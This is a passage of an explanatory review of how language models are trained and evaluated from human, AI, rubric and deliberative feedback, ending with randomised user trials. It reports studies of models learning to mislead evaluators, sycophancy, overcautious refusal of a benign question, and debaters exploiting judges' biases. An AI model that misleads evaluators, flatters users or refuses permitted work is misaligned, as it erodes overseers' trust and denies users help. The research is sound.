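Both of these experiments used models that are now obsolete. Since then, developers have increasingly used rubrics in training as well as evaluation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. The model judge's total score for an answer becomes the reward.

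A rubric for the headache case might give six points for sending the patient to emergency care, three for explaining why and one for a kind tone. The kindly worded dark-room reply would get one point out of ten, while a blunt "call an ambulance now" would get six. A rater comparing the two might have chosen the kinder one, but the rubric fixes in advance a higher score for emergency care. It also creates a new loophole, because a model could learn to collect the six points by sending everyone with a headache to hospital. To prevent this, the developers need to include ordinary headaches in the training cases, with rubrics that penalise a needless ambulance.

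Experts can write such rubrics, but writing one for every prompt would be expensive. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had a model derive them from existing preferences. The model examined the preferred and rejected answers separately, quoted the passages that supported each criticism, and then condensed the differences into a few criteria. The researchers kept a rubric only if a judge using it picked the answer preferred in the dataset. They needed only 3,000 examples to train a smaller model to write rubrics this way.

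Reward models seem to lose little accuracy when trained with shorter rubrics. In an existing dataset where most examples had at least seven criteria, removing a few criteria at random and retraining the reward model lowered its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues' results also show how badly an ordinary reward model can do when style and quality conflict. One with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 95.1% on RewardBench, higher than their own best system at 92.8%. But on the hard items of another benchmark, RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, it scored 44.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the rubric-based system scored 83.4%. Training a language model against the ordinary reward model would strongly push it to improve its style first.

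However, these benchmarks measure whether a judge picks the right answer from an existing pair, not what a language model would learn to write to satisfy the rubric. The filter also preserves any fault in the original preferences. If raters preferred an answer because it flattered the user, the filter would keep a criterion such as "supports the user's view" and reject "corrects the user's mistake". A person can at least read such a criterion and delete it, which is much harder to do with a preference hidden inside an ordinary reward model.

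### Approval without correctness

Raters can only reward what they notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model better at getting errors past raters. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests on it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

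Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also accepted far more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

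On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. On the programming task, its code became harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its layout was clear enough for the evaluators to find the error.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique in 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

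Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the experiment with the other reward model, or the programming task, where cuts affected roughly a third of the problems.

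The critique is persuasive about how unusual the training was, but its summary goes too far in attributing the harmful effect in the passage task entirely to the missing text. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the different prompt must therefore have contributed to the different result.

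The measurements with people also remain useful evidence, because the evaluators had the passage and still accepted more wrong answers. They support a narrower claim than the original paper's title suggests: training can make a model more persuasive even if neither the model nor its reward can take account of the truth. Developers could recreate these conditions by accident, for example by rewarding summaries of long reports that the reward model hasn't read.

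### Agreeing with the user

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge the general risk, noting that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has already taught deployed systems to mislead people. The best-known case of training that went wrong in a similar way is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew because it flattered users too much.

This tendency to agree with or flatter the user is called sycophancy. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and others, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, as evidence that people sometimes approve flawed answers because they are sycophantic. (This is a different Sharma from the one who studied copying.)

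Even a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose a user expresses a mistaken opinion, and the starting model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of pairs. A reward model that learns this accurately will score agreement higher by:

log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41

With β = 1, the best possible balance between reward and distance would have the model agree 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With β = 0.1, the value that Sharma and colleagues used in a simplified model of training, the odds of agreeing would rise from 1:1 to:

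e^(0.405 ÷ 0.1) = 58 to 1

The model would then agree with the user's mistake 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters wanted a correction. Real training usually stops before reaching this balance, and other qualities of the answers also affect their scores. But the calculation explains how a chatbot can become much more sycophantic than any of the people who trained it.

Using a model to supply the preferences doesn't necessarily remove human biases. The model has learned from human writing, and often from human ratings too. Researchers also tend to choose the prompt whose labels agree best with human preferences, as Lee and colleagues did. If those preferences favour flattery, a prompt that reproduces the bias will look more accurate than one that corrects it.

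Models are also inconsistent in some of the same ways as people. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared separate ratings with direct rankings of the same pairs of responses, and found that the two disagreed for 60% of comparisons, whether the feedback came from people or from a model. A developer who switches between these formats may therefore change what a model is trained towards, even if the feedback comes from the same source.

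### Answers that a program can check

Persuasion does not increase a reward that is based on a reliable check. Wen and colleagues trained additional models with rewards based on the correct answers, or on all of the benchmark's tests for a program. Correctness increased, and these models misled evaluators much less than those trained on the imperfect rewards.

The check has to be thorough, however. In the main programming experiment, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The researchers chose two because their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. A reward based on the full set of tests made the model better at programming, but the reward based on two tests did not, even though both came from running code.

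A correct answer may also come with a poor explanation. After Wen and colleagues trained a model only to choose the right answers to questions about a passage, its arguments were so unconvincing that evaluators often said they were unsure. The explanation matters when someone has to decide whether to follow the advice. In the headache case, a program could check whether the chatbot named the haemorrhage, but the patient also has to believe it and call the ambulance.

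### Using people and models together

The simplest way to combine human and AI feedback is to pool the labels. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and AI labels for summaries. Raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% when only human labels were used, but the difference was not statistically significant. Humans and the AI had labelled the same pairs, so the AI labels added no new summaries for the reward model to learn from.

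A small set of human labels may be more useful for training a model to label more data. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a weak language model learns from labelled examples and then supplies preferences for a much larger unlabelled set. The statistical review also mentions research from 2026 on recovering human preferences from many biased AI labels and a few good human ones. This resembles correcting a judge's average score but is harder because training a reward model requires knowing which examples the judge gets wrong, as well as how often.

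Models can also help raters notice errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that people evaluated summaries better when a model wrote critiques for them. Evaluating summaries was not hard for these people, so the experiment doesn't show how much critiques would help with an error that most raters can't detect themselves.

Another option is to have a model label the easy pairs and send the others to people. Miranda and colleagues have studied this approach, which is called routing. The difficulty is knowing which pairs are easy. One possible signal is whether the model changes its mind when the answers swap places. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs. With their prices, labelling 10,000 pairs with the model and sending those 18% to people would cost:

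10,000 × $0.06 + 1,800 × $0.67 = $1,806

Having people label all the pairs would cost $6,700. But sending them only the pairs where the labelling model's choice changes when the answers swap positions misses the mistakes the model makes consistently. A model that favours flattery will pick the flattering answer in either position, so the pair will never reach a person. Developers therefore also need to send people a random sample of the pairs that look easy. For difficult subjects, those people should be experts with enough time, since hurried raters may prefer the flattering answer too.

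### Choosing a source of feedback

For mathematics and programming, a thorough automatic check is the best choice, with people or models judging only the explanation. For everyday summaries and conversation, Lee and colleagues' results support using AI feedback, which worked about as well as human feedback and cost much less. The case for AI feedback is strongest when the judge needs no information beyond the text provided, as with a short post and its summary.

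Written principles work well for rules that a developer can state in advance, such as refusing to help someone spy on a partner. A developer who relies on them should also measure the model's helpfulness, to check that it hasn't simply learned to refuse.

In medicine and law, Lee and colleagues themselves recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the standard. Having experts compare every pair would be slow, so a reasonable compromise is to have them write and test rubrics that a model then applies. Ordinary raters are poor judges of whether a diagnosis is correct, but they are still the right people to ask whether an explanation is clear to them.

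None of these comparisons measured outcomes for users. Lee and colleagues had raters rank answers, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 or Claude pick the winners, and Liu and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with recorded preferences. Wen and colleagues came closest, because their evaluators had to make a decision and earned more if it was correct, but the evaluators had no use for the answer afterwards. A trial like Bean and colleagues' could measure the difference in outcomes directly. Researchers would train one copy of a model on human preferences, one on AI preferences and one on an expert rubric, randomly assign participants to the copies, and count how many in each group chose the right course of action.

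## People deliberating over model outputs and rules

People have to settle what a rubric or a set of principles should contain before a model can apply it. In deliberation, they exchange reasons and may change their minds before they decide. If they instead write proposals and vote on them separately, the way raters judge outputs, they don't learn why others object.

### When discussion improves on a vote

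Five raters have to judge whether a chatbot's advice about a headache is safe. Each is right 70% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84, or 84%

If five copies of a model share the same errors, they always vote together, so their majority is still right 70% of the time. In practice, copies answer the same question somewhat differently, and a vote among them usually helps a little.

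Majority voting magnifies raters' tendency to be right or wrong. If five raters were each right 40% of the time, their majority would be right 32% of the time.

Suppose the same five people, each right 70% of the time, talk before deciding. If anyone with the right answer can prove it to the others, the group fails only when all five start out wrong, so it is right 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% of the time. If everyone defers to whoever speaks first, the group is right 70% of the time, the same as one person. Discussion can therefore be much more accurate than a vote or cancel the vote's advantage over one person, depending on whether good reasons persuade people more than bad ones do. Good reasons are more likely to persuade the group when the other members can check them, as doctors can check a symptom against a written case.

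### The Habermas Machine

Some questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, have no correct answer. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator for such questions and tested it with 5,734 people. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

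Participants usually worked in groups of five and never spoke to one another. Each privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, and a second predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. Participants then ranked those drafts and privately criticised the winner. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, which participants also ranked. They then chose between the first winner and the top-ranked revision. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question. Participants were users of the mediator, since they worked with it to produce a joint statement, although nothing outside the experiment depended on the result.

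Tessler and colleagues compared the system with people by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly making one member of each the mediator. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The comparison covered only first drafts, because the human mediators had no round of criticism. That round mattered for the machine, whose revised statements won 64%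 to 68% of the final choices.

The researchers also measured whether people's own positions moved closer together. Their index of group agreement is the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 3 to 2 scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. The index rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In another experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and the index did not change. The convergence therefore came from something in the mediation, not just from learning what others thought. The mediator may not need to be an AI, because an exploratory analysis found a similar effect when the human mediator's statement had won.

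Initial majorities grew more often than minorities, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%. But the statements don't seem to have ignored the minority. By a text-based measure, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones.

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and agreement rose again. After deliberating, 75% of them wanted fewer people in prison, up from 60%, but opinions about Brexit did not change. This virtual citizens' assembly had no expert testimony. The Habermas Machine also does not check facts, so if five people wrongly agreed that a sudden violent headache calls for rest in a dark room, it would write a clear statement of that view.

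### Collective Constitutional AI

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, for rules that a model should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any, which reduced duplicates. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and demands that training on principles could not meet.

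Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

This is just under the cutoff of 0.723, which the researchers chose to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

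*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The score partly answers this objection, because the larger group can't adopt a rule that the smaller one rejects. But it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. If 10% of each group oppose a rule because it would harm them, the rule still scores 0.81 and becomes part of the constitution.

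About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then used Constitutional AI to train one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness.

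The two models performed almost identically on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the public model's answers were slightly less similar than the standard model's to those of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

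Raters who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. The models' harm scores differed by 22 points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model the raters considered safer.

The project shows that a developer can train a working model on rules from the public. It provides less evidence about deliberation, because participants could vote on one another's statements but not reply to them. Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion in future. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) still described measuring whether a model follows individual principles as an open problem.

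### Models that discuss among themselves

Developers can also replace the human discussion with one between models. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for two or more rounds. The final answer is the one that most copies give. This often works better than taking a single answer, but the vote alone might explain the improvement.

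Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of debate by counting the votes before the copies had seen each other's answers. A single copy of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, averaged 72.1% over seven benchmarks. Five copies averaged 73.8% with the best of nine kinds of debate and 76.9% with a vote and no debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the same kind of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, that debate and the vote were practically equal (73.4% and 73.2%). For Llama, the vote still leads without arithmetic.

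Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each copy has some amount of belief in each answer and adds one unit every time it sees that answer. If all five copies start with three units for the right answer and two for a wrong one, each answers correctly 60% of the time. Each copy then reads five answers, including its own. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so its belief becomes six units to four, which is still 60%. If four of the answers are right, it rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale.

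The proof assumes that the copies count answers without weighing the reasons behind them. Debate could still work if right answers came with more convincing arguments. In the experiments, however, the copies' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the mathematical model predicts. Choi and colleagues then changed the rules so that a copy kept its answer whenever it matched the previous majority. In one two-round debate, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

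The comparison should also allow both methods the same number of answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), Ferreira, Liu and Zheng tested 23 small models this way. Three copies debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the researchers compared them with a vote over nine independent answers. These are the averages on three tasks where a single answer left room for improvement:

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
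|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate required processing 3.4 times as much text, mostly because the models had to reread each other's answers. Teams of different models also did about one percentage point worse than a vote among the same models. Debate did correct mistakes, with mixed teams overturning 64% of wrong first-round majorities and teams of identical models overturning 43%. But collecting more independent answers improved accuracy at least as much, with less computation.

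Debate probably doesn't become more useful with larger models. According to *PACE* (2026), a study of 260 set-ups in *Nature Machine Intelligence* found that the benefit of using several agents shrinks as the underlying model improves, and that using several agents hurts performance once the model alone scores above about 45%. That study covered agents with tools as well as debate. *PACE* also cites work in which voting matched or beat debate in 93% of settings with equal limits on text.

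Some results favour debate. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 54.04% for a debate among different models on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, against 52.53% for a simple vote. These percentages fit the 198-question version of the test, which would make the difference three questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Debate would be worth running if developers could tell in advance which questions it helps with. Until then, they should assume a vote will do as well.

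### People and models as judges of a debate

In another kind of debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Researchers hope that this will help people supervise systems that know more than they do, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model, which argues for one answer whether or not that answer is correct.

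Khan and colleagues tested both in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about a text that the debaters could read and the judges could not. With the most persuasive models, the judges were right this often:

| Help available | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

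In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate helped both human and model judges, but people gained more from a consultant than models did and were more accurate in every condition. Kenton and colleagues used only model judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) and covered a wider range of tasks. Debate again beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no hidden text to quote. Part of debate's large effect in the earlier experiment therefore probably came from the debaters giving judges information from the hidden text.

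Later studies chose topics on which judges already had opinions. Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). These judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant contradicted them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who had a consultant. The rise is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate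 works better than consultancy is weaker than it looks because the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the final nine-point difference between them runs from roughly −6 to +24 points.

The title's claim about models also needs qualifying. Without instructions about what to believe, the five commercial models answered correctly about 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, so they had much less room to improve than the people. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the models to hold true or false beliefs, two of the five improved significantly, by seven and ten points. A model that sticks to a false belief it was told to hold may only be following its instructions, so this setup is a poor imitation of a person with a mistaken opinion.

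Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that how a side presented its case could shift people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. Some participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. They had all read the same arguments, so they may have had little new to tell each other. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, barely more often than individual judges (61.3%). Giving confident judges more weight raised the accuracy of the votes to 65.3%.

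Discussion did more harm among copies of the same model. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even when two of the three started with a true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. In panels free to disagree, when only one copy had the right answer, that copy gave it up 25.8% of the time. When only one copy was wrong, it corrected itself just 17.7% of the time. This resembles the earlier example in which everyone defers to the first speaker, except that the copies deferred to the majority.

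Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. This doesn't contradict Ferreira and colleagues' result for mixed teams, because Carro and colleagues compared the same panel before and after discussion, while Ferreira and colleagues asked whether the computation would have been better used for more independent answers.

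### Objections to deliberation

Deliberation takes a lot of participants' time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator speeds up the mediator's work but leaves participants with as much to read and write as before. At 15 minutes per question, groups of five would need 625 hours of participants' time to discuss 500 pairs of answers. Five people rating the same pairs separately would need 433 hours, at the 10.4 minutes per pair that Feng and colleagues measured. Most of the time comes from using five people, but those who deliberate also have to be available at the same time. Discussing rules is a better use of their time than discussing individual outputs, because a group could discuss 20 rubric items in 25 hours of combined time, and a model judge could then apply them to any number of answers.

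A small group may not represent the people its decision affects. Tessler and colleagues partly tested this with their representative sample, but only in the UK. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the American population and then excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. In a March 2023 survey they cite, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the exclusion may have removed a large part of the public. They did not test whether the people they excluded would have chosen different rules.

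Private writing should keep one speaker from dominating, and the Habermas Machine gives every participant's ranking equal weight. But Tessler and colleagues never compared it with a face-to-face discussion, so its advantage over one is an assumption. The closest evidence on dominance comes from the panels of identical models, where the pressure came from the number of members who held a view, not from one forceful member.

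The risk of a popular but wrong consensus is the best tested of these objections, because Carro and colleagues used questions with known answers. Requiring identical models to agree made them less accurate, while discussion made little difference to people's accuracy. Tessler and colleagues measured endorsement and agreement, which can't show whether a group has agreed on something false.

Some critics object to consensus even when it contains no factual error. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, since Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. A follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), suggests that a mediator could instead report what the group agrees on and where its members still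 disagree.

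## Controlled trials with users

The most direct way to find out whether a chatbot helps its users is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people at random to work with or without it. A group can agree on good rules for a chatbot without learning whether it helps the people who use it.

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not tends to even out other differences between the two groups, including ones that nobody measured. Without random assignment, people who consult a chatbot about their symptoms might be younger, more worried or better at describing pain than people who don't, and any of these could affect what they decide. If randomly assigned groups make different decisions, the cause is either the chatbot or luck, and a confidence interval shows how much of the difference could be luck.

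Randomisation protects only the comparison between the groups as originally assigned. It doesn't protect comparisons based on what participants did later, such as whether heavy users of a chatbot did better than light users. It also doesn't explain why the groups' results differ, or show that another chatbot or other people would give the same result.

### The Oxford medical trial

Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested chatbots alone, and people using them, on the same ten medical scenarios. These ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and each included irrelevant details about the patient's life. They randomly assigned 1,298 participants to four groups, each demographically similar to the UK population. One group used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use their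 usual sources, and mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. Participants chose a level of care and named the medical conditions they based it on. To be correct, the level of care had to match the doctors' agreed answer, and at least one condition had to appear on the doctors' pooled list.

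The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times their odds of doing so (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, their odds were 0.5, and the control group's rate would be:

(0.5 × 1.76) ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 1.76) = 0.47, or 47%

The four groups were about equally good at choosing the level of care. They were right 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing, and they tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Each chatbot group's accuracy was less than two percentage points from the control group's, with a margin of error of roughly six points. The chatbots may have helped or harmed a little, but a benefit of ten points is very unlikely. Because the control group could search the internet, this result doesn't show how much a chatbot would help someone with no other source of advice.

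The University of Oxford announced the study under the title *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. Individual conversations support that warning, and chatbot users understood their conditions less well than the control group, but they did not choose worse care on average.

### Where the right answer was lost

The chatbots had two chances to lose the right answer. They could fail to mention it, or the participant could fail to adopt it.

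| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from incomplete descriptions. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Of the 16 people in the close reading whose first message left out necessary information, only seven added symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got similarly narrow answers. The chatbots also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message, although the country was not central to the case. Another recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian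 emergency number.

The two people with the headache scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person to hospital and recommended a dark room to the other. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Sudden onset should change the advice, because it is a classic warning sign of a haemorrhage. But GPT-4o was wrong to recommend a dark room without asking how the headache had started, since the stiff neck alone was reason enough to ask.

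The second drop was larger. Participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the chatbots had mentioned one. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been almost as accurate, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One participant said the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld some information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it.

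The fall from an average of 94.9% to under 34.5% may exaggerate the loss, because a model that lists many conditions needs only one to match. The loss is smaller for the level of care, where this problem doesn't arise. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, compared with at most 44.2% for the people using them. Even a participant who always followed the chatbot's best advice would often have chosen the wrong care.

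Participants who used GPT-4o were nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions. A developer who had asked only for participants' opinions would have counted the chatbot as a success.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often cite medical exam scores as evidence that a chatbot is ready for patients. To test whether such scores predict how users perform, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams. Each question mentioned a condition from the trial's scenarios. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. In 56 of 60 comparisons (ten scenarios, three models and two kinds of answer), the model scored higher on the exam questions than its users did in the trial. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

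Exam scores were also largely unrelated to how well people did on each scenario. This evidence is weaker because some scenarios matched very few exam questions, and the noise in such small samples can hide a real relationship. Only six questions were about tinnitus, for example, and a model that can answer 80% of all tinnitus questions could easily score 67% or 100% on six of them.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and chatbot. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the human participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

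Simulated patients that score too high could still be useful to developers if they did worse in the same scenarios as people. But simulated and human accuracy were only weakly related for the level of care. When simulated accuracy was 30 points higher in one scenario than in another, human accuracy was only six to ten points higher, depending on the chatbot. Bean and colleagues found no relationship for medical conditions.

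However, each of these estimates is based on only ten scenarios. The slope for conditions with GPT-4o was −0.01 ± 0.34, so it could be as high as the slope for the level of care, which was 0.33. The results show that these simulations were a poor substitute for people, but not that simulated and human difficulties are unrelated.

### Older models and written cases

All three models date from 2024. The scenarios covered common conditions, and Bean and colleagues caution that rare ones might give different results. The participants were also working from written cases, and their own health did not depend on the answers. This could have made the chatbots look worse than they would in real use, because someone with a real headache can answer a follow-up question from experience, while a participant can only consult the written case. It could also have made them look better, because a real patient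 may be too frightened or ill to type a careful message.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with people using models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have tested newer models without users. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave more acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems than two other models. All three still made major safety errors and sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was.

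Records of real conversations can't replace repeating a trial either. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found that the share of high-risk health conversations in four countries rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. But nobody assigned people to those models at random, so later users may have asked about more dangerous problems.

A newer chatbot could help users more by asking about missing symptoms, or by recommending one clear course of action instead of several possible diagnoses. Testing it on exam questions that supply all the facts would not show either improvement.

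### Programmers who felt faster

In the medical trial, people did not benefit from answers the models could give. METR's first experiment with programmers also found no benefit from AI, and it measured how far the programmers misjudged how much AI was helping them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Because every programmer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between programmers could not explain the result.

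| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the programmers would believe it had taken 80. Their forecasts of how long each task would take still correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

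The measured times came from the programmers' own reports after each task, but the researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

The estimate of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). METR (2025) considered it a much more robust finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Even if AI slowed the programmers by only 2%, they were badly wrong to believe it had saved 20% of their time.

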